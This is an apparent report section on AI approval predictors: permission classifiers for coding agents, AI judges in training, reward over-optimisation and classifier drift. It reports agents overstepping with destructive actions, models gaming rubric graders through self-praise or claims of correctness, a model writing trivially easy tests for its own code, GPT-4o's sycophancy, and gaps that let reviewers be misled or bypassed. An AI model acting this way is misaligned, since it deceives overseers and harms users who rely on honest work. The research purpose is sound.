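The third row shows a gap in what auto mode reviews. It doesn't review edits inside a project because Anthropic assumes that users can check and reverse them. In the benchmark, some project files also controlled the computing jobs and stored data, so editing one had the same effect as a command that the classifier would have reviewed. The agent used the file editor because the usual command was unavailable, not because it was trying to evade anything. This arrangement is less common in ordinary programming, although companies do manage some infrastructure this way.

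The classifier did badly even on the actions it reviewed. In the higher-risk half of the benchmark, the overall false refusal rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The classifier became more cautious without getting much better at telling authorised targets from unauthorised ones. It also tended to miss precise commands aimed at one wrong target more often than broad commands aimed at many, although the mix of tasks explains part of that difference. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% with no checks to 32.8%, about four more tasks out of 128.

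Ji and colleagues stress that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. A miss rate is an average over a particular set of dangerous actions, so a set with more hard cases has a higher rate. Suppose the classifier misses 70% of dangerous actions when the request is ambiguous and 5% when it is clear. If 18% of the dangerous actions follow ambiguous requests, the overall rate is

0.18 × 70% + 0.82 × 5% ≈ 17%.

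If all of them do, it is 70%. The 5% and 18% are invented, but the two studies' results are related in much this way. Anthropic found that most misses happened when the classifier misread the user's consent, and AmPermBench consists almost entirely of requests where consent is easy to misread. Its high miss rate is a reason for caution when giving an agent vague instructions on shared systems, but it is a poor estimate of the risk in everyday coding.

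Much of the difficulty comes from missing information. A tool's output may be the only evidence of whether a job belongs to the user, but auto mode withholds that output from the classifier. Anthropic has since begun to give the classifier some facts directly, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work, which Claude Code now checks.

That kind of information seems to help against attacks too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions and gave some of the successful ones to Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the improvement carried over to new attacks,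 this supports Drexler's claim 6, that challenges can improve a predictor, better than fixing a single reported bypass does.

### Why predicting clicks is the wrong target

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. The March figure was 93%. A program that approved every prompt would therefore predict users' decisions with 97% accuracy, but it would never block a harmful action.

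A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The planted commands are what show the problem. Testers approved 910 of the 1,053, so a perfect predictor of their clicks would have let through 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode gave the same answer as the tester only 247 times (137 + 110), which is 23%. Two ways of scoring the same decisions on these commands give opposite rankings:

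| Reviewer | Agreement with testers' clicks | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of clicks | 100% | 14% |
| Always approve | 86% | 0% |
| Auto mode | 23% | 89% |

Collecting more clicks would not fix this, because people's answers get worse as the prompts accumulate. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on software practitioners' accounts of their own decisions, finds that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and argues that they should not count as permission to approve the same thing in future. A click on "allow" in the middle of a task is weaker evidence than the "always" and "never" answers in the data-sharing study described earlier, which were at least deliberate statements about the future.

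Code review shows signs of the same habit. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the tenth of reviews where reviewers had the least experience to 42.4% in the tenth where they had the most, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it, because the agents' code may also have improved over that time. Later reviews also took longer, which doesn't look like simple carelessness, though a growing backlog could explain the delay.

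Often the approval prompt doesn't give people enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. If a harmless-looking command runs a script that deletes files, a person who approves the command has not approved the deletion.

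Some recorded decisions are better evidence than others. When Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are clearly reading the plans, though they may reject bad designs more often than dangerous ones. Refusing a permission prompt is also more informative than approving one, because the user has to decide to interrupt the work. Anthropic used employees' refusals to find some of its 52 examples of overeager actions. A developer could sensibly learn from these records while giving little weight to the much larger number of approved prompts.

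Auto mode is useful because it applies a written standard instead of predicting whether the user would click "approve". The standard is that an irreversible or far-reaching action needs explicit consent. People set it when they have time to think about what could go wrong, so it is closer to considered approval than their answer to the fiftieth prompt of the day. Someone may well endorse the rule and then approve a command that breaks it an hour later.

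This changes how claim 1 applies, because a model trained on the most directly relevant records of people's reactions would learn to approve almost everything. The language model behind auto mode probably did learn from people's reactions in a broader sense, since its training text presumably includes many discussions of reckless commands by people who had seen the damage those commands caused.

Even with a written standard, there can be more than one right answer, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers rated the risk of 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

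### OpenAI's and Cursor's versions

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond those limits. A command that the sandbox permits runs without review, even if it damages the project.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Interruptions therefore fell from 720 to three.

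The reviewer also receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It sees tool results and the agent's visible updates, though not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. This should help it find out who owns a job, for instance. But planted instructions in the tool results or persuasive updates from the agent could also influence the reviewer, which is why Anthropic withholds this material from its classifier. OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

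OpenAI reports that Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 83% on real overeager actions, because the test cases differ. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. This test treats a user's approval as proof that an action is harmless, but people also approve dangerous commands, so Auto-review may have been right to deny some of the remaining 0.9%.

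Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to compare the two products directly. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without auto mode, so the result reflects the models far more than the classifiers. The success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no review was 19.03%, which suggests that Codex's sandbox and reviewer together stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review around the time the results appeared.

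Cursor, another maker of coding software, lets its classifier read project files before deciding. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. They also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the written policy was unclear. Repeated runs could provide the measure of uncertainty that claim 5 requires, but Cursor uses them to improve the policy, not to decide when to ask the user.

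### Judging effects instead of commands

All of these reviewers decide before the command runs, so they have to infer its effects. The same command to clear temporary files could delete only those files in one project and the entire source code in another, depending on a script it calls. This is the problem in Drexler's claim 4, that a model may miss consequences nobody foresaw.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, propose running an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. Their system, CAPER, takes a snapshot of the agent's working environment and runs the command there without network access. It records which files changed, which passwords or keys the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares a short report of those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores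 the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The most revealing test used 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that also destroyed something. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, but a tool that did only what it should. An approver that reads only the command cannot tell the two apart.

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
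|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER's approver without a report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same approver with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same approver with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the approver could reduce harm only by becoming more likely to refuse any action, including harmless ones. Reporting predicted effects reduced harm further but didn't reduce these false refusals, while reporting observed effects kept harm low and removed nearly all of them. In the formula for approval given earlier, CAPER replaces the forecast of what an action will do with an actual outcome. This leaves the model with the part of the job that Drexler thought an approval predictor could do.

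The researchers ran Anthropic's software with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent, so that auto mode and CAPER used the same models. The auto mode row therefore doesn't describe the product exactly as Anthropic supplies it. These tasks also suit CAPER, because all the harm was visible in the project's files. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 6.7% with CAPER. When CAPER replaced the classifier within Claude Code, 10.0% ended in harm.

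A trial run is safe only if the sandbox can contain the command's effects. CAPER can restore a deleted file but can't recall an email or a payment, so it has to block outside connections. A command may also behave differently the second time, and an attacker could design one to do its damage later. The method looks promising for changes to files but much less so for an agent that mainly deals with other people.

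### Rules that users write themselves

If clicks are a poor guide to what users would approve after careful thought, users might do better to decide in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip. One group decided whether to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

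People with their own rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who approved everything by hand and 53.9% for people with a model's help. The difference from manual approval was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-assisted group was not after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the people with their own rules later, so the groups were not fully randomised.

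Most participants did not really decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules worked as intended, but people set only 16 of them. Auto mode avoids this problem by supplying default rules that someone has thought through, which apply even if the user writes none.

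The results from the model-assisted group are directly relevant to claim 5. The model referred all seven unrequested actions and three of the 11 requested ones to the user. That is close to what Drexler wanted, since users were asked about every action that might be objectionable and few of the others. They approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the 40% among people who answered all 18 prompts. Fatigue had little time to build up over 18 actions, so the study can't show whether fewer questions would help over a full working day.

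Some of those approvals were probably sound. Among people who approved every action by hand, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Yan counts the call as overreach because it was outside the assigned task, but most travellers might be glad of it even on reflection. Only 21% of the same group allowed the public post about the trip, yet a rule against everything the user didn't request would block both actions.

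## What happens when a model is trained or selected to please an AI judge?

A guard model or permission classifier can only block or allow, while an AI judge scores answers. Developers use these scores to choose between answers, train the model that wrote them, or decide whether to release a new version.

A model trained to please an AI judge can learn to trigger the judge's errors, even if no one is looking for them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training software makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. If an answer scored well because the judge made a mistake, the model becomes more likely to write answers that cause the same mistake.

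Selection can have a similar effect without any training. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* answers to the same prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score.

### How judges produce scores

A reward model learns from human comparisons. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the model to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952:

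P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)) / β)),

where β measures how noisy people's choices are. With β = 1, people should prefer an answer that scores 3 to one that scores 2 about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 points raises this to 95%. Only the difference matters. Two excellent answers and two dangerous ones can both produce a 50% prediction, so a reward model learns which answer people would pick, not whether they would approve of either.

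A rubric grader is a language model that checks an answer against a list of weighted criteria:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for listing common causes and 2 for clear language. An answer that leaves out only the ambulance advice scores 0.5. An answer that meets all three criteria scores 1, even if it contains a false claim, because no criterion covers false claims. Developers use rubrics mainly for tasks such as medical advice, where software can't simply check the answer.

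Companies also use judges to help decide whether to release a new model. They run the model on a set of test questions, have a judge grade the open-ended answers, and compare the grades with the current model's. This selects less strongly for pleasing the judge than training does. But a team that tries 50 changes and keeps the ones with the best grades is still doing a kind of best-of-*n* selection, on models instead of answers.

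### How often do judges agree with people?

The use of language models as judges spread after a 2023 study introduced MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the study's main result was that GPT-4 agreed with people 80–85% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (81–82%).

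Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 newer judges. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, so raw agreement has hardly changed since 2023. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" were equally common, 85% agreement would give

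(0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78.

The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa probably includes them. If so, the judges are fairly good at picking the better answer when people see a difference, but much worse at recognising when people see none. Training a model with these judges would then reward some answers over others that people rated as tied.

Judges vary more on JudgeBench, where each question has an objectively correct answer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.875 there, while Mixtral 8x22B had 0.271. A judge that does well on one test may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench.

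Results in specialist fields depend heavily on which experts' judgments are used as the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) compares 13 studies in which AI judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. By contrast, in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges with clearly defined scoring tasks agreed with five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

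A judge used in training has to grade text written by models, and it may not agree with experts on that text even if it does on human writing. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, tested whether GPT-5.4-mini could replace a human reviewer. Measured against one expert's marks, the model scored 0.60 on answers written by people, above the 0.50 needed to pass, but zero on answers written by models. Another expert might have marked the answers differently.

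### Answer order, length and the judge's own style

Some AI judges favour an answer because of whether it appears first or second. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Qwen 3 8B also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when asked again, so a judge can be consistent and still badly biased. Developers can reduce the problem by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the cost.

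Judges' bias toward longer answers used to be a more serious problem. In the same study, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions, and they caution against assuming that the bias is gone. A rubric can bring it back indirectly, because a longer answer is more likely to mention whatever the criteria require.

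Preference for the judge's own answers is still common. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. For each answer, the researchers calculated

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means the judge ranked its own answer too favourably. Comparing ranks for the same answer prevents a model from looking biased merely because it writes well. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The effect was about half as large in simulated patient consultations.

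The judges showed the bias even in the main test, where Ansari and colleagues hid who had written each answer. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, and it remained when they removed the rubric. One plausible explanation is that a model with a mistaken medical belief will both state it in its answers and mark it as correct when grading. If so, hiding names won't help, and a model that trains on its own grades may reinforce its mistakes.

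The size of the self-preference bias depends on the models and the task. Yang and colleagues compared answers of about equal quality and found that some of their 20 models favoured their own answers while others marked them down. More capable models were not reliably fairer. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign of the bias in its three judges. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it even with yes-or-no criteria, which should leave little room for subjective judgement.

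### How quality can fall while the score rises

A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can still become misleading once another model optimises for its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect, which they call over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Measuring true quality would have required a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to play the part of the people. It labelled 90,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model for a smaller model's score and checked the results with the large one. For best-of-*n* selection, true quality followed

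*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *R* is the improvement in true quality, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the judge. The distance *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would normally write. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

The table uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, so quality peaks at *d* = *a* / (2*b*) = 5 and returns to zero at *d* = *a* / *b* = 10. It also assumes the judge's score rises in proportion to *d*, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw at larger distances. The last column comes from their formula for best-of-*n*, KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

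| Distance *d* | Judge's score | True quality | Answers to choose from (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | about 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | about 150 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | about 200 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | about 10⁴⁴ |

With these constants, nobody could generate enough answers to reach the peak. Gao and colleagues tested up to *n* = 60,000, or *d* ≈ 3.2. A less robust judge has a larger *b*, which brings the peak closer. With *b* = 0.25, the peak comes at *d* = 2, after about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues found that *b* shrinks as the reward model gets larger.

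Noise is the first of two effects that reduce quality. If a judge's score is true quality plus random error, choosing the highest score means choosing partly for error. When quality and error vary by the same amount, only half of the apparent gain is real. In this simple case, noise slows improvement but never reverses it.

The second effect can reverse it. As answers become less like those the judge learned from, the patterns the judge relies on may stop holding. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep raising the score long after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this is mostly what *b* measures.

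Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different formula, *R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), and needs a larger *d* for the same gain, so the values of *d* for the two methods aren't comparable. With both methods, quality first rises and then falls.

The 2022 experiments leave out an important source of error, the gap between what people choose and what they would approve of on reflection. The large reward model defined true quality, so the results measure only how well the smaller judges imitated it. The models were also too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

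*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Overoptimization can therefore occur even without a separate judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human data. In their theory, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

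√min(ln *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the judge and *K* is the limit on KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, further optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may do harm. More data helps very slowly: going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln *M* by only about 40%. Their experiments, which again used a large reward model in place of people, fitted this pattern closely.

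### Experiments with rubric graders

The same rise and fall appears when language models grade with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much, grade answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

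Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, can also be wrong. But the scores it gave fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose. If it were only stricter by a fixed amount, the gap between their scores would have stayed the same.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined which criteria a model learned to satisfy. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on about 10% of medical criteria, judged against the majority verdict of three leading models. During training, the study examined only criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. The three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. The rates before and during training have different denominators, but they show why a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on answers produced by training.

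With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes than the weaker one, but they were of similar kinds, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or accepting a related idea in place of the required one.

Better grading didn't fix problems in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with answers from the original model. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about 1.1 points more complete than the original's, but 0.9 points less factually correct and 2.9 points less concise.

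About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. This weighting probably explains much of the result, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test that by changing the weights. The preference for the original model also came from AI judges, since no people took part in the comparison.

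In a more controlled experiment, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The trained model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find the bias sooner when good answers already had the feature. In the other two settings, the feature was probably too rare for the model to discover in time.

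The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Training without the added bonus for self-praise raised the score to 47.4, but training with the bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Models can also exploit graders by asserting that their answers are correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a case in which training answers scored 0.83 on average. When a model regraded them with instructions to ignore such assertions and to quote supporting text for each criterion, the average fell to 0.42.

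### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but it didn't isolate a single cause. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

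A small example shows how an apparently useful signal can have this effect. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Main signal only | 60% main signal, 40% user ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | **0.80** | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.60 | **0.72** |

Neither signal has changed its verdict, but the flattering answer now wins. Training would then make that kind of answer more common.

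OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which used prepared test questions, generally looked good, but none of its release checks specifically measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few subjective impressions against the good results and chose to release the update.

The user trial was not a very independent check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were the check most likely to make different mistakes, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the ratings.

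OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

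OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release even when the numbers looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers. These changes let people block a model that scores well, but only for problems that the testers notice.

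### What can developers do about it?

Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that combining reward models can reduce the harm from over-optimisation. But judges often share mistakes, so agreement within a panel is poor evidence that the panel is right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three AI judges agreed much more about how comprehensive an answer was than three human annotators did, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The annotators barely agreed among themselves, which limits how high that correlation could be.

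Fresh human labels address a different problem, which is that the judge was not trained on the kind of answers the model now writes. Developers can collect new human comparisons of those answers and retrain the judge on them. Gao and colleagues estimate that spreading the same total distance over *k* rounds would add *bd* ln *k* to the final quality. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.1 and *d* = 5 in the reinforcement-learning formula, four rounds would raise quality from about 4.2 to 4.9. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and the calculation assumes that each new judge is as robust as the last. New labels also help only if people judge the answers correctly. More thumbs-up ratings would not have fixed GPT-4o, because users liked the flattering version.

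Developers can also limit optimisation by penalising the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't improve quality at a given distance from that behaviour. The developer still has to know when to stop, and can't tell from the training judge's scores. A stronger judge's scores can help if the developer never trains on them. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal based on how much the model's likely answers change when it is shown the rubric. That signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the three leading models' scores.

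Another approach makes the judge harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the model couldn't keep relying on the same shortcut. In late training on science questions, this raised the average score from the stronger judge from 50.4% to about 57%. Quality still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all criteria were kept. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in a rubric before training, which could help with the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

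Checkable rewards replace the judge's opinion with a program's check, such as running code against tests or comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution. They are usually the best option where they exist, but the check must cover what people want, and the model must not be able to weaken it. In the MONA experiment described earlier, ordinary training taught a model to write very easy tests for its own code. Software may check a dose or a citation in advice to a patient, but not whether the advice as a whole is wise.

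### Does claim 3 hold when the predictor guides training?

Claim 3 is that predictions of approval can supply defaults as well as constraints. Training supplies defaults better than vetoes do, because the model keeps the habits the judge rewarded and no longer has to consult the judge. Some of those habits are useful. Wang and colleagues' model improved on HealthBench when they trained it without the planted bias, and Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model kept improving on the same benchmark throughout training with the stronger judge.

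A model trained or selected to please an AI judge also acquires the judge's mistakes. Drexler describes engineering design in which predicted approval adds the standard useful features, which is close to using a rubric that rewards an answer for what it contains. In the rubric experiments, the answers had more of the features the rubric rewarded, but other judges considered them worse overall. When a model learns its defaults in training, people or a judge that the model hasn't trained on therefore need to check the whole result.

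Training a model to satisfy a judge also makes that judge less useful as a constraint, because its approval becomes weaker evidence that the model's answers are good. A developer who wants a veto later should therefore reserve a different predictor for it. Claim 3 holds in training only up to a point that depends on the judge, the data behind it and the amount of optimisation. Developers can't find that point from the judge's own score, because the score kept rising after quality had begun to fall.

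## Do they stay accurate after deployment?

A predictor can lose accuracy even if nobody trains a model to please it. This loss after deployment is drift, and it has four main sources:

1. Users' traffic changes. For example, people invent new jailbreaks and share them.
2. The written policy changes. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology rules in August, many of the old classifier's correct blocks became false refusals.
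3. The guarded model changes. A probe that works on one model's activations may not work on the next model's.
4. The classifier or judge changes. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for example, now runs by default on a newer model than the one Anthropic tested in March.

Adding time *t* to the earlier formula for average error separates these sources:

average error at time *t* = Σ *p*ₜ(*x*) × *e*ₜ(*x*), summed over all exchanges *x*,

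where *e*ₜ(*x*) is 1 if the classifier's current verdict differs from the one the principal would now give. New traffic changes *p*ₜ. A new policy changes the principal's verdict, and a new classifier changes the classifier's. A new guarded model can change the traffic, because it writes different answers, and also the classifier's verdicts, if the classifier reads its activations.

### When traffic changes

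Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured drift on chatbot prompts from February to December 2023. They trained a jailbreak detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The harmless prompts came from real conversations, but the researchers estimated the timing of many jailbreaks from votes on a website where people shared them.

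Accuracy can fall much further when the new traffic is of a different kind. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes an entry in a public competition to judge whether an AI model's written reasoning was safe. One of the entry's classifiers, based on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, had an average F1 across the safe and unsafe classes of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test set. The training examples were in one language and averaged 40 to 56 steps of reasoning, while the test examples covered more than 15 languages and averaged five steps.

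The validation scores were also a poor guide to which system to use. XLM-RoBERTa had the highest validation score, but a much simpler classifier based on word frequencies beat it on the test set, scoring 0.500. The final entry relied mainly on prompting Claude Sonnet 4.6 and scored 0.660. This may mean that a general model with written instructions depends less on the style of its training examples. However, Condrey reports no validation score for that system, so it is unclear how far its score fell.

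Traffic to few services would change this much overnight, but a company that launches a chatbot in new countries could easily face a similar problem. It would not detect the problem with a validation set taken from its existing traffic.

### When the guarded model changes

Some classifiers read a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces to represent a text. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a model update by adding noise to the embeddings of small Qwen models while leaving the toxicity classifier that read them unchanged. Noise of about 0.02 reduced the classifier's chance of scoring a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (its ROC-AUC) from 85% to roughly 50%, no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8.

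Sahoo and colleagues describe this noise as turning the embedding by about one degree. Taken literally, however, their formula for random noise adds 0.02 to each of roughly 900 dimensions, for a total length of about

0.02 × √900 = 0.6,

compared with 1 for the embedding itself. That would turn it by about 30 degrees. They also caution that real model updates may change embeddings in other ways. The experiment shows that a broken classifier can remain confident, but it is weak evidence that small updates break classifiers.

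A developer who changes the guarded model should retest any classifier that reads its embeddings or activations, including the linear probe in Anthropic's 2026 system. Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining after every update and checking the result on labelled examples, which they say is uncommon in production. Changes in embeddings or activations don't affect guard models that read only text, such as Llama Guard.

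### Why drift is hard to see

Correct labels usually arrive late, if at all. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and a detector's miss rate rises from 0.2% to 5.5%, as in the 2023 data, misses per million prompts rise from 2 to 55. A reviewer who checked 10,000 of the allowed prompts at random would find, on average, about 0.02 misses before the change and 0.55 after it, so they would most likely find none either time.

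Counting blocks doesn't help much either. In this example the count would fall from 998 to 945, which could just as well mean that fewer people tried. If a new kind of harm gets past the classifier, the number of blocks may not change.

False refusals are hard to find for a different reason. A blocked request gets no answer, so nothing happens afterwards to show that the answer would have been harmless. Unless the user complains, reviewers have little reason to look at the request again.

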